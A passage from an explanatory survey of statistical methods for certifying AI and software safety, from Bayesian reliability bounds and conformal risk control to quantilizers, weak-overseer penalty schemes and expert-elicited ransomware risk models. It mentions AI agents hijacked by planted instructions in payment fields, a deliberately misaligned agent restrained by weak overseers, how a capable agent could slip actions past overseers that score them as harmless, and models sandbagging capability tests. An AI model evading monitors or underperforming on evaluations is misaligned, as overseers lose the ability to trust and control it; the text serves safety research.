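All these mileages assume that each mile is an independent trial. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) showed how to include doubt about this assumption in the assessment. Their later work on correlated tests extended the method to records that contain failures.

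They add a second unknown, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. If this equals the overall failure rate, the tests are independent. If it is higher, failures and successes both come in runs. In the extreme case, every test repeats the first result. A system like this with a failure rate just above b has a probability of about 1 − b of passing the first test, and if it does, it passes all the others. A thousand passed tests are therefore no better than one at ruling out such a system.

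Suppose that in the earlier example, with b = 0.001, ε = 0.0001 and θ = 90%, the assessor assigns one of the remaining ten percentage points to positive correlation. The guaranteed confidence then reaches 95% after about 1,010 clean tests instead of 830. It peaks at 98% after roughly 4,500 tests, then falls below 95% after about 15,600 and reaches 50% after 45,000. By then a system that fails once in 10,000 uses would probably have failed at least once, whereas more tests do not make a clean record less likely for a perfectly correlated system. If the assessor cannot rule out that all ten points belong to positive correlation, confidence never rises above about 90%, so testing is futile.

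Perfect correlation represents some ordinary mistakes, though it sounds far-fetched. Salako and Zhao mention tests that happen to be easy and a checking procedure that misses real failures. The coffee-ordering agent's automatic gate would probably have kept producing a clean record however long it ran.

Still, confidence falls to 50% partly because the assessor has claimed so little. In the worst prior, even the good systems fail once in 10,000 uses, because the assessor has not claimed that any are better. If the assessor can justify assigning ten of the 90 points to a system with no faults, confidence levels off at about 91%, because a faultless system can also pass any number of tests. Salako and Zhao consider that assignment reasonable for a simple reactor protection system but not for a self-driving car, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning.

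One failure among many successes can even help, because it rules out the most troublesome explanation, that every result simply repeats the one before. Confidence can then approach 100% with enough further successes, provided that the initial doubts about independence were not too strong, but this may take a very large number of extra tests.

The size of the doubt matters greatly. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system has passed 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests were independent, the 99% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.000047. If the assessor is 0.35% confident of positive correlation, the limit is 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. Few people could say whether their doubt about independence is 0.1% or 0.35%. The obvious response is to put less effort into rerunning the same tests and more into checking that the tests vary and that the grader catches failures.

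### Conservative for one claim and not for another

Finding the worst prior for one question about a system and reusing it for every other question can produce dangerously optimistic answers. Suppose the system in the running example has passed 100 tests and θ is again 90%. To find the lowest justified confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.001, the assessor puts the remaining 10% just above 0.001, which gives 91%.

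Suppose the assessor instead wants the highest justified value for the expected failure rate, the average of the possible rates weighted by their posterior probabilities. Systems that fail often raise this average, but systems that fail very often would not have passed 100 tests. The average is therefore highest, at 0.00049, when the 10% is put at a rate of about one in 100. Using the first prior would give 0.00018, which is too low. Conversely, an assessor who used the second prior to calculate confidence in the 0.001 limit would get 96% and declare that the system had passed the 95% target, when the guarantee was only 91%. Zhao and colleagues found errors of both kinds in their vehicle examples, all of them too optimistic.

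Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, call conservatism "relative, not absolute". The worst prior depends on the claim, the observations, the stated beliefs and the statistical model. They compare CBI with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under that prior, 4,602 demands without a failure support 99% confidence that the next 46 will also succeed, 90% for the next 500 and 82% for the next 1,000.

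Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probability that the uniform prior assigns to each of three ranges, and assumed the worst within each range. The three claims now required 46,861, 49,322 and 51,882 clean demands. About nine-tenths of this testing is needed only because they no longer assumed the shape of the uniform curve within the ranges. The extra testing is sensible if nobody had a reason to believe in that shape, and it is hard to think of such a reason for a safety-critical system.

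The observations can also mislead if the records omit something important. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either lets a self-driving car carry out its planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can intervene needlessly or miss a real danger. Some logs record which of these errors occurred, and others record only that there was a failure.

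The difference can matter a great deal, but only after a failure. Suppose the assessor's belief concerns only the total error rate. Then every sufficiently reliable monitor might make only one type of error, such as missing dangers. If so, a log that shows a needless intervention could not have come from a sufficiently reliable monitor. The guaranteed confidence therefore drops to zero after such an error, and no number of later successes can restore it. An assessor with the cruder log does not know which type of error occurred, and so calculates that confidence can recover.

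Both assessors used the worst prior, but the one with less information reached the more favourable conclusion. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of errors consistent with the log and reporting the lowest result, which may well be zero. An assessor can avoid a zero by supplying a floor for each type of error, for instance by showing that comparable monitors always make a few of both. Recovery is then possible but slow. In one example, the monitor makes 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. An assessor who knows the type of error then needs about 10 trillion more, roughly 1,000 times as many as one who does not.

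### Releasing a few vehicles first

Most developers cannot drive hundreds of millions of test miles before they sell anything. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that only large-scale deployment can resolve the uncertainty about safety, but that this uncertainty prevents developers from justifying deployment with high confidence. In 2022, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed a workaround that Salako and Muhammad call "confidence bootstrapping". A developer starts with a few vehicles, uses CBI to calculate a lower limit on the chance that they will operate without failure over a limited period, and expands the fleet as the failure-free record grows.

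A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the software has no dangerous fault and makes no claim about the other 10%. Before the first mile, the guaranteed chance of operating without failure is 90% for even the shortest period, because software with a fault might fail at once. After any number of clean miles, the guaranteed chance of driving the same distance again without failure is 97.4%, and for a tenth of that distance it is 99.6%, according to a formula in Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper. A company can therefore limit the risk at each stage by limiting how quickly it expands.

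The first stage still depends entirely on the prior, so the company has to limit that stage's risk by other means, such as low speeds or human supervisors. Because nobody expects a self-driving car to be faultless, the assessor would also have to replace "no dangerous fault" with a very low failure rate. The guarantee then holds only over distances that are short compared with the average distance between failures at that rate. It also assumes the vehicle and the roads stay the same, but companies usually update their software and move into new areas as they expand.

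### Where the starting confidence may come from

CBI replaces a complete prior with one or two numbers, but it can't supply them. Zhao and colleagues would accept several kinds of evidence for θ. The most convincing is evidence about safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as a simple backup that stops the car. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods, and if it is enough to prevent accidents, much of the confidence in it carries over to the whole vehicle. Failure-free simulation can add to this confidence. For the initial value, Zhao and colleagues suggest taking the fraction of similar systems that had passed similar checks and later turned out to be free of safety faults, then lowering it somewhat to be prudent.

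Zhao and colleagues reject using the rate at which human drivers take over from the car as a ready source for the prior. Companies testing on Californian roads have to report this rate, and it has tended to fall as the vehicles improve. But drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes fail to notice a danger, and they may become less attentive as the car gets better. A downward trend also does not show that the latest update was an improvement. Zhao and colleagues would consider using the trend to set a prior only if someone first cleaned up the data and showed that the forecasting model's very high-confidence predictions had usually been right.

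The record of earlier products has the clearest statistical basis. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) treats software development as a random draw from all the programs that a given process might produce. The probability that a new program is faultless is then a property of the process, and assessors can learn about it from earlier programs the same process produced for similar problems. They can know that an earlier program has run for a long time without failing, but they can never be sure that it was faultless.

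Even ignoring that difficulty, the evidence accumulates slowly. By the rule of three, a team would need about 30 earlier systems, all faultless, to show with 95% confidence that its process succeeds at least 90% of the time. Few teams have built that many similar safety-critical systems, so θ usually depends on judgement about how similar the earlier systems were and how much the verification was worth. Salako and Muhammad (2026) accept this and recommend formal methods for obtaining such judgements. They also say that the evidence need not determine a single correct value. If several values of θ are defensible, the assessor should calculate the result for each.

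The 90% in the vehicle example has no such evidence behind it. Zhao and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and they say more work is needed on how to justify priors strong enough for the safety levels people now want. A strong prior is easiest to justify for something like a reactor shutdown system, which is simple enough for its designers to have got it right and may have predecessors with long clean records. It is much harder to justify for a new language model, because users have repeatedly found ways around the safeguards of earlier models. An honest estimate of θ for a strict goal would then be well below 50%, and CBI would require more clean tests than the rule of three.

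## Third view: replace the estimate with something measured or controlled

Supporters of a third approach try to avoid needing the prior belief that conservative Bayesian inference still requires. They measure the risk on labelled cases, and if conditions will change, they try to set the size of the change themselves.

### A threshold from 200 labelled cases

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to answer patients' questions. If the model's confidence falls below a threshold, a nurse answers instead. A higher threshold means fewer wrong answers from the model but more work for the nurses. The hospital will accept wrong answers from the model on at most 5% of all questions. It has 200 past questions for which doctors have checked the model's answers.

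Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns these 200 cases into a threshold. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, state the rule. Choose the least strict threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × measured risk + B/(n + 1) ≤ tolerance

where n is the number of calibration cases and B is the largest loss a single case can cause. A wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, so B is 1. With n = 200 and a tolerance of 5%, the measured risk may be at most 4.5%, or nine wrong answers in 200. The second term treats the next question as if the model were certain to get it wrong.

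To see why this works, suppose the hospital also knew the outcome of the next question. It could then pick the least strict threshold that keeps the average loss over all 201 cases at or below 5%. Under exchangeability, the next question is equally likely to be any of the 201, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most 5%. Because the hospital doesn't know the outcome, it assumes the worst, which can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never adds wrong answers. The expected loss therefore stays within 5% whether the model is good or bad, and nobody has to state a prior.

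The rule also sets a minimum number of cases. Even with no errors, B/(n + 1) must not exceed the tolerance, which takes at least 19 cases for 5% and 999 for 0.1%. The rule of three needs about 3,000 error-free tests for 0.1%, because it gives a stronger assurance.

### What the average conceals

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, but the hospital has only one. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives an example with 500 calibration cases and a tolerance of 10%, in which there is a 48% chance of drawing a set that leads to an error rate above 10%. For the hospital, the chance of exceeding 5% is about 45%, and one calibration set in 20 gives a true error rate above roughly 7.7%. To be 95% sure that its own threshold keeps the rate within 5%, the hospital could allow only four wrong answers among the 200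 instead of nine.

Even that correction assumes a calibration set of fixed size. Hultberg and colleagues show that if the hospital keeps adding cases and recalculating, corrections of this kind will keep failing in the long run. They derive a somewhat larger correction that holds, with a chosen probability, at all sizes simultaneously, and prove that no correction that shrinks faster can do so.

The average also covers all cases, so frequent harmless ones can hide rare dangerous ones. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that send emails or make payments by filling in fields, while an attacker plants instructions in the text the agents read. About 12% of the fields specified a target, such as the recipient of a payment. If a developer limits violations to 1% of all fields, up to about 8% of the target fields can be compromised. In one test, the controller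 let through every attacked target field, yet the overall violation rate was 2.9%, within the 10% limit.

Their remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each type of field. With a 1% budget for target fields, this kept violations between 0% and 0.3% across six models, though the agents scored only 9% to 15% on a measure of usefulness. The method needs enough examples of each type. Calibration sets contained at most 22 fields with passwords or other credentials, so the lowest limit anyone could certify for those fields averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. This problem would be most severe for a guarantee covering every individual question, since each group would contain a single case.

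Some losses do not fall steadily as the threshold becomes stricter. If the loss is the share of false claims among those a model leaves in its answer, a stricter threshold may delete true claims and keep a false one. The standard proof does not cover such losses. Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the expected loss can exceed the tolerance by only a limited amount, which depends on how many thresholds the developer tries. With 100 thresholds, the excess is at most 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases and 1.8 points for 10,000. A developer can subtract this amount from the tolerance in advance, if the tolerance is large enough.

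### The supplied bound returns

All of this assumes that next month's questions resemble the calibration cases. If they don't, someone has to say how different they can be. For any loss between 0 and 1, the risk can rise by at most the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that moves from some cases to others. In the worst case, all of that probability moves from cases the model handles correctly to cases it gets wrong.

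Suppose an engineer supplies a distance of 0.03, which weakens the guarantee from 5% to 8%. The true distance could be 0.10, for instance if a new clinic joins the service and a tenth of the traffic becomes a type of question that the model always answers confidently and wrongly. The risk can then be as high as 15%, but the hospital still reports 8%. To keep the total at 5% with a distance of 0.03, the hospital could calibrate for 2%, which allows three errors in 200. With a distance of 0.10 this is impossible, because the distance alone adds 10 percentage points, more than the 5% the hospital tolerates.

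The most direct alternative to guessing the distance is to measure again under the new conditions. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, did this for software that finds cars in laser scans of a road. They set a threshold for discarding uncertain detections so that no more than a given share of the rest would be wrong. They then applied thresholds chosen under one condition, unchanged, to another, switching in both directions between near and far distance, clear weather and rain, or one dataset and detector and another. In one case, with a limit of 10%, 9% of the remaining detections were wrong in clear weather and 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections had not fallen, so a developer watching only that measure would have missed the problem.

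But fresh measurements need a lot of data. When Patel and Jung counted every frame as an independent observation, they could decide whether the limit held in 168 of 240 cases. Recordings are a better unit than frames, because frames from the same recording often show the same cars half a second apart. When they counted recordings instead, they could decide only five cases. Confirming a limit of 1% under their test takes at least about 370 independent recordings, even if none contains an error, and they had between 9 and 12 recordings in rain for each test.

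### Reweighting old data

A developer who knows how the mix of cases will change can reuse the old data. Suppose that 150 of the hospital's 200 questions were easy and 50 were hard, and that the model got three of the easy ones and six of the hard ones wrong. The measured risk is 4.5%. In the new clinic, half of the questions will be hard, so hard cases will be twice as common as in the calibration data and easy cases two-thirds as common. Weighting each case by the matching factor, called a likelihood ratio, gives a risk of 7%. The total variation distance is 0.25, so the cruder bound would have been 29.5%.

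Knowing the ratio therefore helps a great deal, but the method works only if the ratio is known and has an upper limit, W. In the version that Aldirawi and colleagues analyse, the allowance for the next case grows from B/(n + 1) to W × B/(n + 1). If some kind of question can become ten times as common, the allowance with 200 cases is almost 5%, which uses up nearly the whole tolerance even if no errors are counted. Aldirawi and colleagues leave a guarantee for estimated ratios to future work.

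In *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, Lou and Luo (2026) prove that when the weights are estimated on separate data, with high probability the risk in use exceeds the tolerance by at most B times the sum of three terms. The first is the ordinary sampling error. The second is the average error in the weights multiplied by half the difference in risk between the most and least dangerous kinds of input. The third is the amount by which outcomes have changed for the same inputs, for example because a new drug has made old answers wrong.

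The hospital example can be used to check the product. Suppose the developer expects 30% of the new clinic's questions to be hard, but the true share is 50%. The reweighted risk is 5%, so the threshold seems acceptable, but the true risk is 7%. The weights are off by 0.4 on average, and hard questions are ten percentage points riskier than easy ones. Multiplying 0.4 by half that difference, or five points, gives the two points the developer missed. If the model were equally reliable on both kinds of question, the error in the weights would not affect the risk estimate.

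This shows developers that they can protect themselves by making the model's reliability more even, but someone must still supply the bound. Lou and Luo say that the error in the weights cannot be determined from the data. One warning sign can reveal when the weights have become very poor, but they caution that "absence of alarm is not evidence of safety". The change in outcomes cannot be estimated without labelled cases from actual use.

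Sometimes a method should refuse to certify a system. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider an operator who promises both that few of the system's answers will be wrong and that it will answer at least a given share of questions. Without the second promise, a system could meet the first by answering almost nothing. They prove that if the developer knows only an upper limit on the likelihood ratio, no method can reliably certify both promises in every case where they can be kept, however much data it has.

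They therefore add the assumption that the shift changes only the proportions of groups the developer has defined in advance. In a test with 1,024 settings, their method certified 583 when given the true weights and only eight when it had to estimate them. None of these certificates was wrong. Inserting estimated weights into the formula without allowing for their error led to statistically clear violations in 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues tried to carry a guarantee from one real question-answering dataset to another, their method did not certify the system.

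### Setting the ratio instead of guessing it

In these examples, the outside world causes the shift. But when a developer replaces an old AI agent with a newly trained one, much of the shift comes from the agent itself, and the developer can calculate that part. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Anyone with both the old and new policies can calculate how many times more likely the new one is to take a given action. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) also cap this ratio. Their method, presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is probably the best case for the third view.

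For example, an agent that handles complaints might have a trusted policy that passes 90% of them to a colleague, offers a voucher in 9% and pays a refund without checks in 1%. A new policy, trained to please customers, passes on 20%, offers a voucher in 30% and pays a refund without checks in 50%. In this example, unchecked refunds are always harmful and the other actions never are. The developer doesn't know this, but has 1,000 past decisions by the trusted policy, each labelled with whether harm followed.

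The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the trusted policy's probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 2, the three probabilities after the cap are 20%, 18% and 2%. They add up to 40%, so rescaling turns them into 50%, 45% and 5%. Rescaling can therefore make an action more than β times as likely as it was under the trusted policy, in this case five times.

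The algorithm starts with a β so low that the capped policy matches the trusted policy, then raises it step by step. At each step it reweights the 1,000 labelled decisions by the ratio between the capped and the trusted policy. It also adds one imaginary decision with the highest possible weight and the worst possible loss, as ordinary conformal risk control does for the next case. It stops when the resulting risk exceeds the tolerance and keeps the previous β.

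| Cap β | Passed to a colleague | Voucher | Unchecked refund | Estimated risk, with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 1.5 | 57% | 39% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 5.5% |
| No cap | 20% | 30% | 50% | 52% |

With a tolerance of 5%, the search stops at a β just under 1.7. The agent then offers vouchers about four and a half times as often as before, and the risk stays within the tolerance. In use, the new policy proposes an action, and the system accepts it with a probability that depends on the cap. If the system rejects the proposal, it draws another. At β = 2, the system would accept every proposal to pass on a complaint, 60% of the proposed vouchers and 4% of the proposed unchecked refunds.

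An obvious alternative would be to estimate the risk of several new policies from the old data and choose the boldest one that looks safe. This tends to select a policy whose risk the data happen to understate. Prinster and colleagues avoid the problem by building the choice into the calibration. Their theorem limits the expected loss to

tolerance + (the larger of the tolerance and B − tolerance) × ε

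where ε is the average percentage by which β would change if one calibration case were replaced by another. If ε is 2% in the example, the limit is 6.9% instead of 5%. The theorem needs no smoothness constant for the unknown loss, because the cap itself prevents the policy from changing abruptly as β rises. A developer could probably estimate ε by repeating the search with individual cases left out, but the formula does not supply it.

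The theorem also assumes exact weights. After several rounds of retraining, calculating them requires too much computation, so the software treats all past policies as a single mixture and takes the largest weight in a sample as the maximum. The proof does not cover these approximations, and the evidence for them comes from experiments.

### Three experiments

The first experiment tests only the thresholding part of the theory and does not cap a policy. Prinster and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to nearly 5,000 medical questions, divided into individual claims. The method deletes claims with low model confidence, and the loss is the share of remaining claims that are false. Averaged over 25 random divisions of the data, this share stayed at or below each of the 20 tolerances they tried, from 0.5% to 10%. The method kept at least as many true claims as two older methods, and often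 many more. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo also labelled the claims by comparing each with a reference answer, so the experiment shows control only of the errors that its labels captured.

The second experiment does use the cap. A learning program chose which records to study next from three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. It began with 48 records, about ten of which were used for calibration, and added ten more one at a time. Without the cap, it tended to choose unusual records, which the researchers had made more likely to break an artificial constraint. With a tolerance of 20%, the cap kept violations at the target while the program's predictions improved. In some cases the predictions became more accurate than without the cap, probably because the program wasted fewer choices on records that broke the constraint.

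In the third, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, an artificial stand-in for protein design. Some combinations of symbols were forbidden, and without a cap, more than 80% of the proposals soon contained one. The cap reduced this share to the chosen tolerance, and with tolerances above 60% the search found slightly better sequences than it did without a cap. In a further comparison at a tolerance of 40%, the cap kept violations well below that level, while a standard method for optimising under constraints exceeded it at every setting tried.

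These results show that the mechanism works and doesn't have to make a system less useful. But a forbidden sequence in a simulation only wastes an attempt, and a 20% or 60% chance of serious harm would be unacceptable. Strict tolerances need far more data. Suppose the trusted policy has a clean record, and a developer wants to let some actions become ten times as common. To allow this for the next decision, the developer needs about 190 clean decisions at a tolerance of 5%, but nearly 10,000 at 0.1%. With only 1,000 clean decisions and a tolerance of 0.1%, the new policy could hardly differ from the trusted one.

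### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed an earlier form of this idea in 2016, for AI systems whose goals might be subtly wrong. A system that always picks the highest-scoring action will find any action whose high score is a mistake. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the best fraction q. With q = 10%, no action is more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

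A quantilizer makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the expected value of any non-negative cost is also at most 1/q times as high. If people acting in the usual way cause a disaster once in 10,000 actions, a quantilizer with q = 10% causes one at most once in 1,000. The bound holds for every kind of cost at once, including costs nobody has thought of, and it needs no labels. The designer chooses q but has to supply the cost of the base distribution.

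Conformal Policy Control gives up this generality to gain precision. A quantilizer has to assume that the harmful actions are the ones whose probability rises most. Conformal Policy Control uses labelled data instead, so if the capped policy favours useful actions and harmful ones become rarer, the algorithm can detect this and raise the cap further.

Both limits weaken when harm takes several steps. If a system can make each of five steps ten times as likely, it can make the whole sequence 100,000 times as likely. A designer can avoid this by applying the limit to complete plans, but then needs a trusted distribution over complete plans, which is much harder to obtain.

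### What someone must still supply

Capping the ratio removes the guess about how far the agent's own behaviour will shift. The guarantee still depends on other premises, the most important being that the reference policy is safe. Prinster and colleagues consider this a mild requirement, since any policy will do if its true risk is within the tolerance. That is reasonable for an agent that replaces a well-tested one, and the developer can check it against the calibration data. But a task that nobody has done before may have no such policy. The cap also rules out any action that has zero probability under the reference policy, so an agent can't discover a completely new solution, good or bad.

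Prinster and colleagues also assume a stationary environment. The developer knows how the agent will distribute its actions, but not which situations the agent will meet or how the world will respond. For example, customers may learn that the new agent is generous and send more false complaints. Prinster and colleagues say the developer may then have to recalibrate or accept some loss of control. The size of that loss is another number like the 0.03 in the hospital example.

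The guarantee also depends on B, the largest possible loss. If the loss is whether harm occurs, B is 1 by definition. If it is the number of patients harmed, someone has to estimate the most patients a single action could harm. With a tolerance of 0.05 patients harmed per action, calibration needs at least 19 cases if that maximum is one and at least 999 if it is 50.

Finally, the labels have to be right. If the company in the example notices only half of the harmful refunds, the algorithm will raise the cap until unchecked refunds make up about 8.4% of decisions, while its estimate stays at 5%. The theorem would still hold for the harm the company notices.

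### Adjusting caution during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, drop the assumption of a stable environment altogether. In their method, several overseers, which may be smaller and weaker models, score each action that an agent proposes. The system also scores a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and the baseline's, and the system picks the action with the highest value of

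usefulness − λ × penalty

λ rises after every harmful action and falls slightly after every harmless one. With a target of 1%, a harmful action raises λ by 99 times as much as a harmless one lowers it, so λ stays level only if one action in 100 is harmful. If harm is more frequent, λ keeps rising and the system becomes more cautious. Overman and Bayati show that under this rule the long-run rate of harm meets the target even if an adversary chooses the situations. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the measured rates were close to the targets. On the programming tasks, weak overseers also restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned.

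The proof requires the system to be "eventually safe", which means that a high enough λ stops the harm. For this to hold, the overseers' signal must have some minimum strength on every harmful action. If an action beats the baseline by 10 points of usefulness and carries a penalty of 0.5, the system rejects it once λ reaches 20. If the penalty is 0.01, λ has to reach 1,000. If the overseers give a harmful action the same scores as the baseline, the penalty is zero and no value of λ will stop it. The minimum signal strength is therefore a bound that someone must supply, and a capable agent trying to get an action past its overseers has a strong incentive to look for one that they score as harmless.

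The guarantee also covers only the long-run rate of harmful actions, so a target of 1% permits about 100 in 10,000. λ rises only after someone notices that harm has happened. This may be acceptable for faulty code that a developer can still reject. But if nobody can undo the harm, λ would have to be high enough before the first action, and someone would have to supply that starting value.

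## Fourth view: ask experts for numbers

Supporters of a fourth approach ask experts to estimate how many criminals will use a new AI model, how often they will attack and how much damage they will do, then combine the answers into a figure for the total risk. They rely on estimates because nobody can measure these quantities in advance. There are no labelled cases from which to calculate a threshold, and a developer can't cap criminals' behaviour as it can its own agent's.

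Their main argument, like the case for explicit world models, is that decisions already depend on unwritten estimates. A company that releases a model has in effect judged the expected harm acceptable. Most companies' safety policies require extra safeguards when a model reaches a certain level in tests of dangerous capabilities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that these policies leave the risk unmeasured, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. If the company writes its estimate down and splits it into parts, other experts can see exactly where they disagree with it. Numbers also make mistakes easier to detect. Almost any outcome fits a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. If the prediction is a tenfold increase in damage and annual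 losses hardly change, someone can look for the error.

Nuclear safety is the usual precedent. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke catastrophic accidents down into smaller events, assigned a probability to each and combined the probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, take inspiration from the study but doubt that its methods transfer easily. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings, and its errors can be hard to recognise.

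### One ransomware gang, step by step

The research organisation SaferAI developed the method set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and Murray and colleagues applied it to nine types of cyberattack. The researchers first choose the scenarios. Kinds of attacker, target and attack can combine in 560 ways, and the researchers keep a few that are realistic, have happened before and are likely to change with AI. This favours familiar attacks over new ones. In one of the nine scenarios, criminal gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies through unpatched software, copy and encrypt the data, and demand a ransom.

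The researchers then divide the risk into four factors: the number of gangs, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They split the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics, and estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one worked. Without help from AI, they put the chance of getting into the network at 60%, of running malicious code at 50% and of gaining an administrator's rights at 70%. Six further steps have chances between 65% and 90%. All nine must succeed, which happens in 6.4% of attempts. The expected damage is then

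10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Each of these inputs is uncertain. The number of gangs could plausibly be between 1 and 40. For the number of attempts, Murray and colleagues calculated 150 from the work a gang can handle, 350 from past cases and 400 from the income it needs to stay together, and settled on 200. They inferred from past cases that each gang member carries out three or four successful attacks a year, or 30 to 40 for the whole gang. But 200 attempts at a 6.4% success rate produce only 13 successful attacks. A reader who trusted the past cases would put the damage nearly three times higher. Readers can raise this objection only if they can see the working, which is a good reason to publish it.

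The next step is to link each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI models. Murray and colleagues use Cybench, which consists of security puzzles, and BountyBench, which consists of real software vulnerabilities. They ask experts questions such as "If this is the hardest task an AI model can reliably solve, how likely is a gang with that model to get into a company's network?" For each question, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons in a workshop led by skilled forecasters, and then answer again alone. With ten factors and five tasks for each, one scenario takes 50 sets of answers per round.

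The link to benchmarks is probably the weakest part of the method. The researchers tied success in extorting a ransom to Cybench because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well a gang can encrypt data, though they admit that neither benchmark suits this step. Their questions are also based on the assumption that a model solves every task up to a certain difficulty and usually fails at harder ones, but real models solve some hard tasks and fail at easier ones. The best agent on BountyBench that the researchers knew of had solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. They added these ranks to get 113 and treated the agent as if it had solved the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. This conversion leaves out the agent's success on the three hard tasks, which matters if a gang needs exactly the skill that one of them requires.

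Finally, a program simulates the total. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. Because all the values in a draw come from the same expert, the simulation keeps a pessimistic expert's estimates together. It also corrects an error in the simple multiplication above, which used the most likely value of each factor. If the number of gangs were between 1 and 40, and most likely 10, the researchers' formula would put the average at (1 + 4 × 10 + 40)/6, or 13.5. Estimates of damage also extend further above the most likely value than below it, so multiplying the most likely values tends to understate the expected harm.

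### What the experts answered

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. All nine worked on the ransomware scenario, the only one with human estimates of AI's effect. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder.

Some of this is arithmetic, since a probability that starts at 60% can't rise above 100%, while the number of gangs has no such ceiling. But the experts also disagreed about what holds criminals back. Some thought AI would attract few new gangs because the main obstacle is not technical. For example, LockBit, a group that supplies ransomware to other criminals, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to reuse old ransomware without joining such a group. A model's score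 on either benchmark can't resolve this disagreement.

A few answers were odd. One expert gave a figure one third of the baseline, which implies that help from AI would make the attackers much worse. Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave identical estimates for all the tasks linked to one factor, perhaps through carelessness or perhaps after concluding that the factor does not depend on AI. Each of the nine experts contributes 11% of the final distribution, so one person's mistake can noticeably affect it.

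The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they perhaps should if they know their colleagues disagree. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts apparently adjusted their ranges for disagreement and others hardly did, but the simulation gives all their ranges the same weight.

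### Why agreement is weak evidence

If nine experts made independent errors of similar size, averaging their answers would cut the typical error to a third, but it would not reduce an error they all shared. The experts in this study saw the same baseline figures and took part in the same discussion, which can spread a bad argument as easily as a good one. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the whole group might be far from the truth.

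*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports a small test of whether reviewers accept whatever figures they receive. The researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch gross errors, but the test involved only one reviewer, who would probably have accepted an error that most of the profession shared.

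The same paper identifies a shared error that could outweigh all the others. Every estimate assumes that the benchmark results show what a model can do. If the testers failed to draw out the model's best performance, or if the model deliberately did badly, all the risk models built on those results would understate the risk, even if the experts all agreed and answered every question correctly.

The estimates are hard to check against real attacks, because criminals do not publish their failures and victims often keep quiet about successful attacks. No data directly connect a benchmark score with a rise in crime. SaferAI's researchers hope to register predictions before other teams run experiments that compare people working with and without AI. They also expect that once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per gang will rise substantially, enough for security firms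 to notice. Even then, it would be hard to attribute the rise to a particular level of capability, because the models keep improving while the firms count attacks.

### AI models as estimators

Human experts need weeks or months to complete a single scenario, so Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight. The model played five characters with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

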